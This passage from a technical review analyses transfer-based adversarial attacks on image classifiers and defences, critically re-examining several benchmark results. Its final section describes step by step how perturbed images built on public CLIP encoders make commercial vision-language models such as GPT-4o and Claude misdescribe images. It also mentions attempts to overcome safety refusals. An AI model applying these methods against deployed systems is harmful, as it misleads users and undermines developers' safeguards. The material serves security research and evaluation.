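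g − λ(g − g₋)/h = (1 − λ/h) · g + (λ/h) · g₋

The result is a weighted average of the gradients at two nearby points, so PGN is closer to variance tuning than its formula suggests.

MEF, the strongest gradient-based attack in the benchmark, also looks for flat maxima. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, described an earlier version. They want the average loss around the image to be high and its standard deviation σ low, even at the least favourable nearby points:

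maximise over x′ the minimum over nearby points of [ average loss − λ · σ ]

Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker draws 20 random points around the current adversarial image, each up to 2ε away per pixel.
2. The attacker shifts every point by 0.15ε per pixel in a direction likely to lower the loss.
3. The attacker computes the gradient at each shifted point and adds the average to the running sum.
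4. The attacker moves the image in the direction given by the signs of the running sum.

For step 2, the attacker estimates the direction from the gradients of the previous two steps. This takes no extra computation, so Qiu and colleagues need only half as much as the best earlier method. They also prove that their method reduces to PGN if the attacker skips the shift in step 2 and keeps the neighbourhood small.

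The standard deviation in the objective probably matters little in practice. Qiu and colleagues set λ to the step size divided by the number of steps, or about 0.0006, so even a standard deviation of 2 lowers the objective by only about 0.001. Most of the attack's advantage must therefore come from where it samples the gradients. It is also unclear why flatness helps transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* acknowledges that its evidence is experimental and that there is still no theoretical explanation.

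### Varying or retraining the surrogate

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, compare a transfer attack with training on too little data. A developer who has only a few training images makes altered copies of them. An attacker who has only one surrogate can make altered copies of the surrogate, by changing the image in different ways before the network sees it. Their attack, OPS, maximises

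average over δ and op of L( op(x′ + δ) )

Here δ is a small random perturbation and op is a random transformation. The transformations include ordinary data augmentation, changes in scale, and the resizing and padding from DIM. OPS also chains several transformations together and draws δ from ranges of different sizes.

Guo and colleagues justify this by arguing that the target lies close to the surrogate in the space of all possible classifiers. But they define the distance between two classifiers as the difference in their average losses, so two networks that each misclassify a different 20% of images can be at distance zero. The argument shows that good classifiers have similar average losses, but not that the same perturbation fools them, so the support for OPS has to come from its results.

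DRA retrains the surrogate before the attack. Its training objective combines the usual classification loss with a penalty on the distance between two gradients:

distance = ‖ ∇ₓ log p_θ(y | x) − ∇ₓ log p(x | y) ‖

The first gradient is the direction in which the surrogate assigns a higher probability to class y. The second is the direction in which real images of that class become more common. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, but score matching can estimate the distance between the two gradients from examples.

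Suppose images have one input value, x, and those of class y follow a normal distribution around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 0.4, the gradient of the class's log density is −10, because typical images lie at lower values. If the surrogate's own gradient there is +2, an attacker who wants to lower its confidence would reduce x. This makes the image more typical of its class, so it is unlikely to fool another network. Retraining pulls the surrogate's gradient towards −10, so the attacker raises x instead and moves the image away from where class y is common. Other networks trained on similar data are then more likely to misclassify it too.

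### Results by defence

The table shows untargeted success rates in percent. VGG-16 and ViT are undefended, and VMI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with variance tuning.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
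| DIM | 71.0 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 30.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 75.2 | 42.3 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| DRA | 96.8 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

HGD offers little protection against the newer attacks. The success rate against it rises from 17.9% with MI-FGSM to 98.1% with OPS, much as it does on undefended networks.

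NRP does poorly even against weak attacks. I-FGSM has a higher success rate against NRP than against any of the seven undefended networks other than the surrogate. An ordinary ensemble attack with four surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) succeeds 93.8% of the time against NRP, compared with 63.0% against HGD and 20.6% against DiffPure, possibly because the classifier behind the NRP purifier was one of the four surrogates. Wang and colleagues do not name that classifier, so the 93.8% figure may overstate how well an ensemble attack would work when NRP protects a network that is not among the surrogates.

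DiffPure withstands most attacks much better than the other defences, but OPS still fools it on 88.9% of images. OPS makes its perturbations survive random noise and many transformations, which may help them survive the noise that DiffPure adds. Like OPS, MEF and PGN use gradients from neighbouring points, but they fool DiffPure only about half as often.

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are the most resistant defences, and DRA is the strongest attack on both. Apart from DRA and OPS, no untargeted attack in the benchmark exceeds a success rate of 50.5% on the adversarially trained network or 44.9% on the smoothed one. Using four surrogates barely helps, raising MI-FGSM's success rate on the adversarially trained network from 40.6% to 43.4%. DRA's success suggests that the choice of surrogate matters more here than how the attacker follows its gradients. A surrogate whose gradients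 match the data distribution may rely on features that the defended networks also use.

The results for randomised smoothing are consistent with its mathematical guarantee. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 24.3, far larger than the guarantee covers on ImageNet.

### Subtracting the clean error

I-FGSM, the weakest attack in the table on most targets, has a 39.7% success rate on the adversarially trained network, higher than its 36.5% on undefended VGG-16. Almost all of the 39.7% comes from images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, which Wang and colleagues count as successes.

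The network's clean error is not reported, but the table allows an estimate. The lowest error under an untargeted attack on this network is 38.4%, from the generator attack ADA. An attack could in theory correct more mistakes than it causes, but this is unlikely over 1,000 images, so the clean error is probably 38.4% or somewhat less. The next table uses 38.4% to recalculate the results. Its last column gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors, assuming that it corrected no mistakes.

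| Attack | Reported success (%) | Rise in error (points) | Share of correct images fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.9 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| PGN | 49.0 | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 22.5 | 36.5 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 32.4 | 52.6 |

If the true clean error is 35%, every attack gains another 3.4 points and the differences between the attacks stay the same.

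After the correction, DiffPure looks more vulnerable to MEF than the adversarially trained network does, although MEF's reported rates against them are similar, at 44.3% and 47.6%. I-FGSM scores only 8.7% against DiffPure, so DiffPure's clean error is probably below 9%, and MEF adds at least 35 points to it. MEF adds only about 9 points to the adversarially trained network's error. However, that network makes far more mistakes in ordinary use, which an operator would also have to weigh.

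A white-box attacker could cause more errors with much smaller perturbations. Wong and Rice report 43% accuracy, or 57% error, under PGD at ε = 2/255, while MEF causes less error than this at 16/255. The comparison is rough, because the two studies use different images and Wang and colleagues do not specify which trained network they used. But it suggests that the network resists most transferred perturbations because they are poorly matched to it, and that it would not withstand perturbations of 16/255 from an attacker who had its weights.

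### Newer attacks that do not beat older ones

Wang and colleagues found that many newer attacks do worse than older baselines. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, averages 52.7% over all 13 targets, including the surrogate. Nine of the benchmark's 19 gradient-based attacks from 2022 or later have a lower average. Two of these, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, also average less than MI-FGSM, a 2017 attack that averages 38.3%.

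The same is true of attacks that transform the input. DEM, published in 2020, averages the gradients of several copies of the image, each resized by a different amount. Its average success rate is 68.1%, and seven of the 15 later attacks in this category score lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which left out strong baselines or compared a transformation attack only with gradient-based ones.

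Their own comparison is not entirely fair either, because the attacks need different amounts of computation. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, or ten per image, while MEF needs 200 with Qiu and colleagues' settings. OPS needs T · (N_p · N_e + 1) gradients, where T is the number of steps and the other two numbers are how many transformations and random perturbations it samples. With ten steps and ten of each, OPS computes 1,010 gradients per image. With 30 of each, the largest setting that Guo and colleagues tested, it computes 9,010.

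Some of the newer attacks that lose to VMI-FGSM may therefore just use less computation, and part of OPS's lead may come from using more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future studies report how much computation each attack uses, but their result tables don't include it. Computation hardly matters to an attacker with only a few images, for whom OPS or DRA is the obvious choice. The benchmark is less helpful to somebody who has to alter a million images.

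### Targeted attacks

Clean error hardly affects the success rates of targeted attacks, which are close to zero on the more resistant defences. Apart from OPS, no targeted attack exceeds 0.3% on the adversarially trained network, 0.4% on randomised smoothing or 2.9% on DiffPure. On NRP, one ensemble attack reaches 18.1% and the others reach at most 3.5%.

Targeted attacks can still achieve high success rates. L2T, which learns a sequence of image transformations during the attack, succeeds on 80.5% of images against VGG-16 and 41.5% against ViT. It also succeeds on 86.8% against HGD, so HGD fails against targeted attacks too.

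The benchmark's results for targeted OPS are very different, at 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, 36.3% on randomised smoothing, 48.8% on NRP and 39.1% on DiffPure. These figures are probably wrong. The same attack reaches only 19.7% on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT, and it would be strange for a targeted attack to succeed more than twice as often on an adversarially trained network as on an undefended one. Untargeted OPS succeeds less often on the adversarially trained network (60.9%) than on VGG-16 (98.8%). Wang and colleagues also write in their discussion that every targeted transformation attack had limited success against the defences.

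The defence columns may count any misclassification as a success, instead of only misclassification as the chosen class. An error in a single entry is a less likely explanation, because the average given for the row matches its 13 entries. The rates of 45.2% and 36.3% would be plausible for an untargeted attack, since they are 7 and 10 points above the lowest untargeted results on the same two defences. Rerunning the public code could confirm how the columns were calculated. Until then, the row is not good evidence that targeted transfer attacks can defeat adversarial training.

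## When the attacker's surrogate is defended too

Combining several undefended surrogates hardly helped against the adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Even SVRE, the ensemble attack by Xiong and colleagues, succeeded on only 43.8% of images, 0.4 percentage points more than a plain ensemble. An attacker can instead use a defended surrogate, as Florian Tramèr did in the MNIST challenge, but most later studies of transfer attacks used undefended ones.

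### Nine attacks across 181 models

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared the two kinds of surrogate on a large scale. They collected 190 models, nearly all public, and dropped nine that did not work with every attack. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and the rest as targets: 12 undefended and 66 defended CIFAR-10 models, and 68 undefended and 17 defended ImageNet models. The defended models came from RobustBench, so most of them use adversarial training and none uses diffusion purification.

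The attacks were untargeted and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Five of them (VNI-FGSM, PGN, OPS, BIA and CDTP) are transfer attacks from earlier sections. The other four are AutoAttack, run on the surrogate; Admix, which blends a little of other images into the input before computing the gradient; SSAH, which aims to keep its changes imperceptible; and LGV, which retrains the surrogate.

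For each dataset, Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended models by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and chose the weakest, median and strongest as surrogates. In the table, "Defended" means the median surrogate. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the defended targets' average error, which was 12.28% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 28.34% on clean ImageNet images.

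| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | ImageNet, undefended surrogate | ImageNet, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 | 1.67 | 8.07 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 | 1.88 | 7.66 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 15.56 | 2.15 | 7.61 |
| AutoAttack | 1.59 | 12.77 | 0.92 | 4.75 |
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 | 3.67 | 6.77 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 6.37 | 1.94 | 2.54 |
| CDTP | 1.03 | 1.65 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
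| BIA | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| SSAH | 0.14 | 0.52 | 1.46 | −0.15 |
| Mean | 2.54 | 9.00 | 1.70 | 4.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the best attack from undefended surrogates raised the targets' error by 4.61 percentage points, and the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. Assuming the attacks never turned a wrong classification into a right one, they fooled about 5% and 20%, respectively, of the images that the targets had classified correctly. On ImageNet, using a defended surrogate raised the best result from 3.67 points to 8.15, which Admix achieved with the strongest surrogate.

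The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. AutoAttack has no features designed to improve transfer, yet from a defended surrogate it added almost three times as many errors on CIFAR-10 as OPS did from undefended ones. Evaluations that use only undefended surrogates therefore overstate how well adversarial training protects against transfer attacks. Adversarial training still protected most images, since the CIFAR-10 targets averaged about 70% accuracy under the best attack.

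Against undefended targets, however, undefended surrogates worked better. On CIFAR-10, they added 71 points to the error, averaged over the nine attacks, while the best defended surrogate added 22. On ImageNet, the increases were 33 and 8 points. An attacker thus does best when the surrogate and target are either both defended or both undefended.

BIA and SSAH are exceptions. On ImageNet, both did slightly better against defended targets when the surrogate was undefended. With the median surrogate, the error fell slightly below the clean error, so the perturbations corrected more mistakes than they caused. These exceptions are weak evidence about matching in general, because neither attack raised the error of the defended ImageNet models by more than 1.5 points with any surrogate.

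A likely reason for the overall pattern is that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail and more reliant on similar, larger features. Suppose an image has four pixels, and a defended target responds only to the object's shape, so its loss has the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1). An undefended surrogate responds to both the shape and a fine texture, and its gradient is (4, −2, 4, −2). PGD uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so it brightens two pixels by ε and darkens the other two by ε, and the effects on the target's loss cancel out.

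A defended surrogate might still respond slightly to the texture, with the gradient (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). All four signs are positive, and the attack raises the loss of both the defended target and the undefended network by 4ε. An attack computed on the undefended network itself would raise that network's loss by 12ε.

### Surrogate robustness and LGV

A more robust surrogate does not clearly work better. Fenaux and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 models by robustness, divided them into ten groups and picked one model at random from each. They used each of the ten as a surrogate against all the other defended CIFAR-10 models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

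They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor, but ten surrogates are too few to establish this. With so few models, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, and a moderate real effect could easily be missed. The results do show that an attacker does not need the most robust model available. On CIFAR-10, even the weakest defended surrogate added an average of 7.15 points to the error, compared with 2.54 for undefended surrogates.

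LGV behaves differently because it changes the surrogate before attacking. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, describe two stages:

1. The attacker takes a trained network and continues training it for 5 to 10 passes through the data at a high, constant learning rate, saving a copy of the weights four times per pass.
2. The attacker runs an iterative attack that uses a different saved copy at each step, in random order.

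The high learning rate moves the weights from where training had settled into a region where the loss changes more slowly. Gubri and colleagues argue that adversarial examples made there depend less on the exact surrogate. In their tests on undefended ImageNet networks, an ordinary iterative attack on one ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 on 29.6% of images, and LGV fooled it on 85.5%. Adding random noise to the surrogate's weights instead of training it further raised the success rate to only 40.5%. Each attack step needs only one gradient, so almost all the extra computation is in the retraining.

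This retraining uses ordinary images, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that it undoes the surrogate's defence. The results on undefended targets support this. With defended surrogates, LGV caused error rates of 52% to 95% on undefended CIFAR-10 models, while no other attack exceeded 33%. On ImageNet, LGV reached 46% to 56%, compared with at most 35% for the others.

On CIFAR-10, the surrogates that did best against undefended models after retraining also did worst against defended ones. From the weakest to the strongest surrogate, the error LGV caused on undefended targets rose from 52% to 92% and 95%, while the error it added on defended targets fell from 9.28 to 6.37 and 3.80 points. One would expect this if the first surrogate kept more of its defence than the third. However, ImageNet does not show the same trade-off, and Fenaux and colleagues do not report the surrogates' robustness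 after retraining, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### A game between attacker and defender

If matching the target helps, an attacker benefits from knowing whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues use game theory to estimate how much a defender gains by keeping this secret. The attacker chooses a kind of surrogate and wants the target's error to be high. The defender chooses a kind of target and wants it to be low. For VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the average error rates are, in percent:

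| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55 | 15.68 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 |

The defender should choose a defended target whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Defending the target lowers the error from 85.55% to 15.68% against an undefended surrogate, and from 29.82% to 29.47% against a defended one. The attacker can work this out and so picks a defended surrogate, which raises the error from 15.68% to 29.47%. Both sides choosing defended models is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Announcing the defence does not hurt the defender, because the attacker already expects it.

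On ImageNet, the same attack has no such stable pair of choices:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

When the attacker uses a defended surrogate, the defender now prefers an undefended target. The attacker would then switch to an undefended surrogate, the defender would switch back to a defended target, and the attacker would return to a defended surrogate. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

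Let q be the probability that the defender uses an undefended model. The defender sets q so that the attacker's two options cause the same average error:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The solution is q = 0.215, which makes the average error 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The same calculation for the attacker gives a 5.3% probability of using an undefended surrogate. If the defender has to announce its choice, it does better with a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error is 36.41%. Keeping the choice secret therefore lowers the error by 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,000 images.

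Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for every attack and found that secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy did not help on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet. They conclude that transparency can conflict with security and see this as a sign of a more general trade-off in AI systems.

Differences this small cannot support such a broad conclusion, because they depend on which surrogate the attacker uses. Replacing the median ImageNet surrogate with the strongest one changes the 36.41% in the table to 36.05%, a bigger change than the benefit of secrecy. On CIFAR-10, replacing the median surrogate with the weakest one turns the stable equilibrium into a mixed one, where the benefit of secrecy is 0.03 points.

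The value of secrecy also depends on whether the game counts total error or only the error an attack adds. On ImageNet, the undefended models have a clean error of 24.22%, about 4 points lower than the defended ones. After subtracting clean error, VNI-FGSM from a defended surrogate adds 10.62 points on undefended targets and 8.07 on defended ones. The defended target is then the better choice against either surrogate, and secrecy loses its value. This is also true of every other attack on ImageNet except AutoAttack, for which secrecy is still worth 0.04 points. An operator does care about total error, but the mixed strategy helps mainly because undefended models make fewer mistakes on ordinary images.

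Secrecy would help much more against an attacker who guesses wrong. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who uses VNI-FGSM and wrongly assumes the target is undefended causes an error of 15.68% instead of 29.47%. The game leaves out this benefit because its attacker knows the table and reasons correctly.

### Adversarially trained surrogates at larger and smaller budgets

*Defense That Attacks* reaches a similar result on ImageNet with a much larger budget of 16/255. It compares 36 architectures, each with both ordinary and adversarial training. The transfer tests use small versions of four architectures as surrogates and eight larger networks as targets. The attack is MIG, which averages the gradients of 20 copies of the image at different brightness levels, weights each pixel by its value and adds momentum.

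The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images and how much their error rose above the clean error. Before the attack, the ordinary targets were 78.3% accurate and the adversarially trained ones 64.3%.

| Surrogate's training | Target's training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Rise in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.88 | 45.4 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 48.09 | 16.2 |
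| Adversarial | Ordinary | 26.58 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 13.16 | 51.2 |

Every adversarially trained surrogate reduced every adversarially trained target to less than 28% accuracy, while no ordinary surrogate brought any of them below 38%. Architecture also mattered. When surrogate and target were both adversarially trained convolutional networks, the target's accuracy averaged 9.0%, compared with 23.8% when the surrogate was a small vision transformer.

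The accuracy of 13.16% is low partly because the defence is weak. *Defense That Attacks* trained its networks on perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of the budget in the transfer tests. Under white-box PGD at 5/255, none of them kept more than 13% accuracy. The result therefore applies to perturbations far larger than those the networks learned to resist.

Against undefended ImageNet targets, Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended surrogates worked far better, while *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarially trained ones worked somewhat better. Different perturbation budgets probably explain much of this disagreement. Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates affect many networks, but each one weakly, so they may need a large budget to succeed. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were also only lightly adversarially trained, which may have left them more similar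 to ordinary networks than Fenaux and colleagues' defended models were.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested both budgets in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. At 16/255, PGD computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended networks on an average of 6.2% of images, while PGD computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, fooled four undefended networks on 78.5%. They argue that such a large budget overstates transfer because the perturbation may simply damage the image's content. But both attacks had the same budget, so the direction of the perturbation must also matter.

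Transfer was much weaker at 4/255. The test used 500 images that all the models classified correctly. PGD attacks transferred between four adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 1.4% to 13.6% of images, averaging 5.8%. OPS averaged 5.9%, so its many transformations gave it no real advantage here. PGD attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one on just 0.4% of images, even though the two had the same architecture.

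Purification did much worse in this study. The attacker ran PGD through a publicly available diffusion purifier followed by a classifier, averaging the gradient over five random runs. At 4/255, the resulting images fooled systems with other purifiers (filtering, compression or diffusion) 80.4% of the time on average. Every system used the same undefended ResNet-50 as its classifier, and the attacker had its weights. The result shows that changing the purifier offers little protection when the attacker knows the classifier. An attacker who had to guess both would probably succeed less often.

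### PubDef: training against public surrogates

A defender can also exploit the fact that attackers often download their surrogates. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, consider an attacker who has every public model for the task but cannot train a new one or send a long series of queries. They expect the operator to stop query attacks by other means, such as monitoring. This leaves the attacker with a limited set of options, each pairing a public model with an attack method.

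Sitawarin and colleagues first treat this as a game in which the defender trains one network against each option and picks one of them at random. With four public models and PGD as the only attack, the best random choice keeps an average accuracy of 73.0%. A single network trained against all four options does better, with 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy depending on which public model the attacker uses. PubDef trains such a network by solving

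min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

Here xᵢ is the image after attack i on a public model, and πᵢ is the weight of that attack. Like the perturbations from the fixed networks in Tramèr and colleagues' method, these perturbations do not depend on the network being trained, so the defender can compute them all in advance.

The defender can give every attack the same weight or adjust the weights during training. On ImageNet, the best version made each weight proportional to the attack's recent average loss. If three attacks have average losses of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, their weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so training focuses on the attack the network currently handles worst.

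Sitawarin and colleagues found that a defender could train against four of the 24 public models, one from each of four groups: ordinary models, models trained to withstand common image corruptions, and models adversarially trained under either a per-pixel or a Euclidean limit. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 88.6% accuracy under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, which combined the 24 models with 11 methods. Leaving the ordinary model out of training reduced this to 83.4%. Leaving out the corruption-trained model reduced it to 56.9%, and leaving out the one adversarially trained under a Euclidean limit reduced it to 60.1%. A defender who trains only against undefended surrogates would therefore remain vulnerable to attacks from defended ones.

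PubDef also resisted attacks that were left out of its training, probably because many of the 264 attacks produce similar perturbations. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made on different models with per-pixel adversarial training had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.04 for those made on ordinary models. This fits Fenaux and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer well between defended models.

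The next table shows the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, in percent. The transfer column gives the result of the most successful of the 264 attacks, and the last two columns are for Square Attack.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Best transfer attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 0.0 | 49.9 | 17.9 |
| Adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
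| PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 | 55.1 | 32.3 |

PubDef lowers accuracy on ordinary images by less than 2 points, while adversarial training lowers it by 17. Against the best transfer attack, PubDef is almost 27 points more accurate than adversarial training.

This lead may be exaggerated. The adversarially trained network is a public ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, and the attacker's 24 public models include a ResNet-50 from the same group. Sitawarin and colleagues define the target as a model outside the public set, but they do not say that they removed this one when testing the baseline. If they left it in, the 36.2% comes from a white-box attack. The network's 57.6% accuracy after 1,000 queries makes this more plausible, because otherwise a transfer attack would have done far more damage than a query attack. An operator who trained a private network in the same way might see a much smaller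 difference.

PubDef offers little protection against other attackers. White-box PGD with enough steps reduces its accuracy to zero, so it is unsuitable for models that run on users' devices, where somebody could extract the weights. Under Square Attack with 1,000 queries, PubDef is 25 points less accurate than adversarial training on ImageNet, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training.

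Under the same attack, adding random noise to the input raised PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% for adversarial training with noise. But Sitawarin and colleagues did not test an attack designed to average out the noise.

An attacker who can train a surrogate is also outside PubDef's threat model. This attacker could use the target to label training images, as Papernot and colleagues did, or use PubDef's public code to train a similar network. In the second case, the surrogate would have the same kind of defence as the target, which favoured the attacker in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a private surrogate could bypass their defence, but did not measure how well attacks transfer from one PubDef network to another.

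## Transferred images against closed vision-language models

PubDef assumes that attackers download their surrogates, and attackers have little choice but to do so when the target is a commercial vision-language model. Such a model (also called an LVLM or MLLM) takes images and text and answers in text. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, keep the parameters secret. The attacker alters an image using public image encoders, sends it to the commercial model and asks for a description.

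These attacks are usually targeted. The attacker chooses a source image, such as a photograph of a dog, and a target image, such as a street market, and alters the first to make the model describe it as the second. Targeted transfer attacks almost never succeeded against adversarially trained classifiers in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but they often change the descriptions that commercial vision-language models give. Researchers have found it much harder to transfer images meant to overcome a model's safety refusals.

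### Matching embeddings

The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Training on pairs of images and captions pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. A photograph of a market therefore ends up close to the words "a busy market" and to other photographs of markets.

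Many vision-language models start with an encoder of this kind and pass its output to a language model. If the encoder's output for the dog resembles its output for a market, the language model has the wrong information before it writes a word. The attacker therefore looks for a small perturbation that solves

maximise cos( f(x′), f(x_tar) ), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the surrogate encoder, x the source image and x_tar the target image. If the dog's embedding is (1, 0) and the market's is (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0. A perturbation that moves the dog's embedding to (0.6, 0.8) raises the similarity to 0.8. The attacker can search for this perturbation with the same gradient steps as PGD. LTP and BIA also work on an encoder's features, but they push the features away from those of the original image instead of towards those of a chosen image.

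The attacker doesn't know the commercial model's encoder, so the attack works only if different encoders represent images in similar ways. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two CLIP encoders and two open vision-language models, using 1,000 captioned images. The late layers of the different encoders were considerably similar. Most attacks use only the last layer, but the most similar layers were not always the last ones.

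### Random crops and several encoders

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines why earlier attacks of this kind failed. Their perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and contained little recognisable detail. Gemini 2.0 used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" to describe 45% to 76% of the failed images, and GPT-4o did so for 6% to 21%. In these cases, the perturbation affected the model's description but contained nothing definite for it to describe.

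Their own attack, M-Attack, repeats four steps 300 times:

1. The attacker cuts out a random part of the source image, covering at least half its area, and enlarges it to full size.
2. The attacker crops the target image in the same way.
3. The attacker computes the cosine similarity of the two crops on three CLIP encoders and averages the results.
4. The attacker changes the pixels in the source crop by a small step that raises the average, and clips the total change to the budget.

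When Li and colleagues matched whole images instead of crops, they obtained the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models, because the perturbation had overfitted to the surrogates. A pattern that works only when the whole image is present fails on a crop, so cropping forces the attack to put recognisable pieces of the target in many places. Nearly all of this benefit comes from cropping the source image rather than the target. The crops must also be large enough to show something coherent. When they covered only 10% to 40% of the image, success on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 57%.

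Using several encoders serves the same purpose as the surrogate ensembles of 2017. Suppose one perturbation has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two encoders, and another has 0.6 on both. The second has a higher average and is more likely to work on an unknown encoder. The three CLIP encoders divide images into patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, with small patches capturing fine detail and large ones preserving overall structure.

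The attacks relied on different surrogate encoders for different commercial models. Removing the encoder with 14-pixel patches reduced the success rate from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0. Removing the encoder with 32-pixel patches hardly affected the rate on GPT-4o but reduced it from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5.

The table shows M-Attack's success rates from March 2025, in percent, on 100 images.

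| Target | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 82 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 46 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 5 | 29 |

At 16/255, the attack also succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4.5, 94% against o1 and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### When a description counts as a success

A classifier either outputs the chosen class or does not, but a description can partly match the target image. Li and colleagues judged success in two ways.

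For the keyword match, people labelled each target image with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked which keywords, or words with similar meanings, appeared in the description. GPT-4o's descriptions of M-Attack's images included at least a quarter of the keywords in 82% of cases, at least half in 54% and all of them in 13%.

Chance matches inflate the lenient keyword rate somewhat, just as clean error inflates a classifier's error rate under attack. AttackVLM, an early attack that matches whole images on a single encoder, reached the one-quarter keyword threshold on 7% to 9% of images with GPT-4o but succeeded on only 2% by the other measure.

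For the other measure, the commercial model describes both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues count a score above 0.3 as a success. But their instructions to the language model define 0.3 to 0.5 as "Related but not highly similar", with the same general theme, and require the same subject only for scores of 0.5 or higher. The language model must also give a high score if one description merely adds information to the other, so a description that mentions both the dog and the market might count as a success.

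The threshold makes a large difference. These are M-Attack's success rates on 1,000 images at ε = 16/255, in percent:

| Required similarity | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8 | 76.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 61.4 | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

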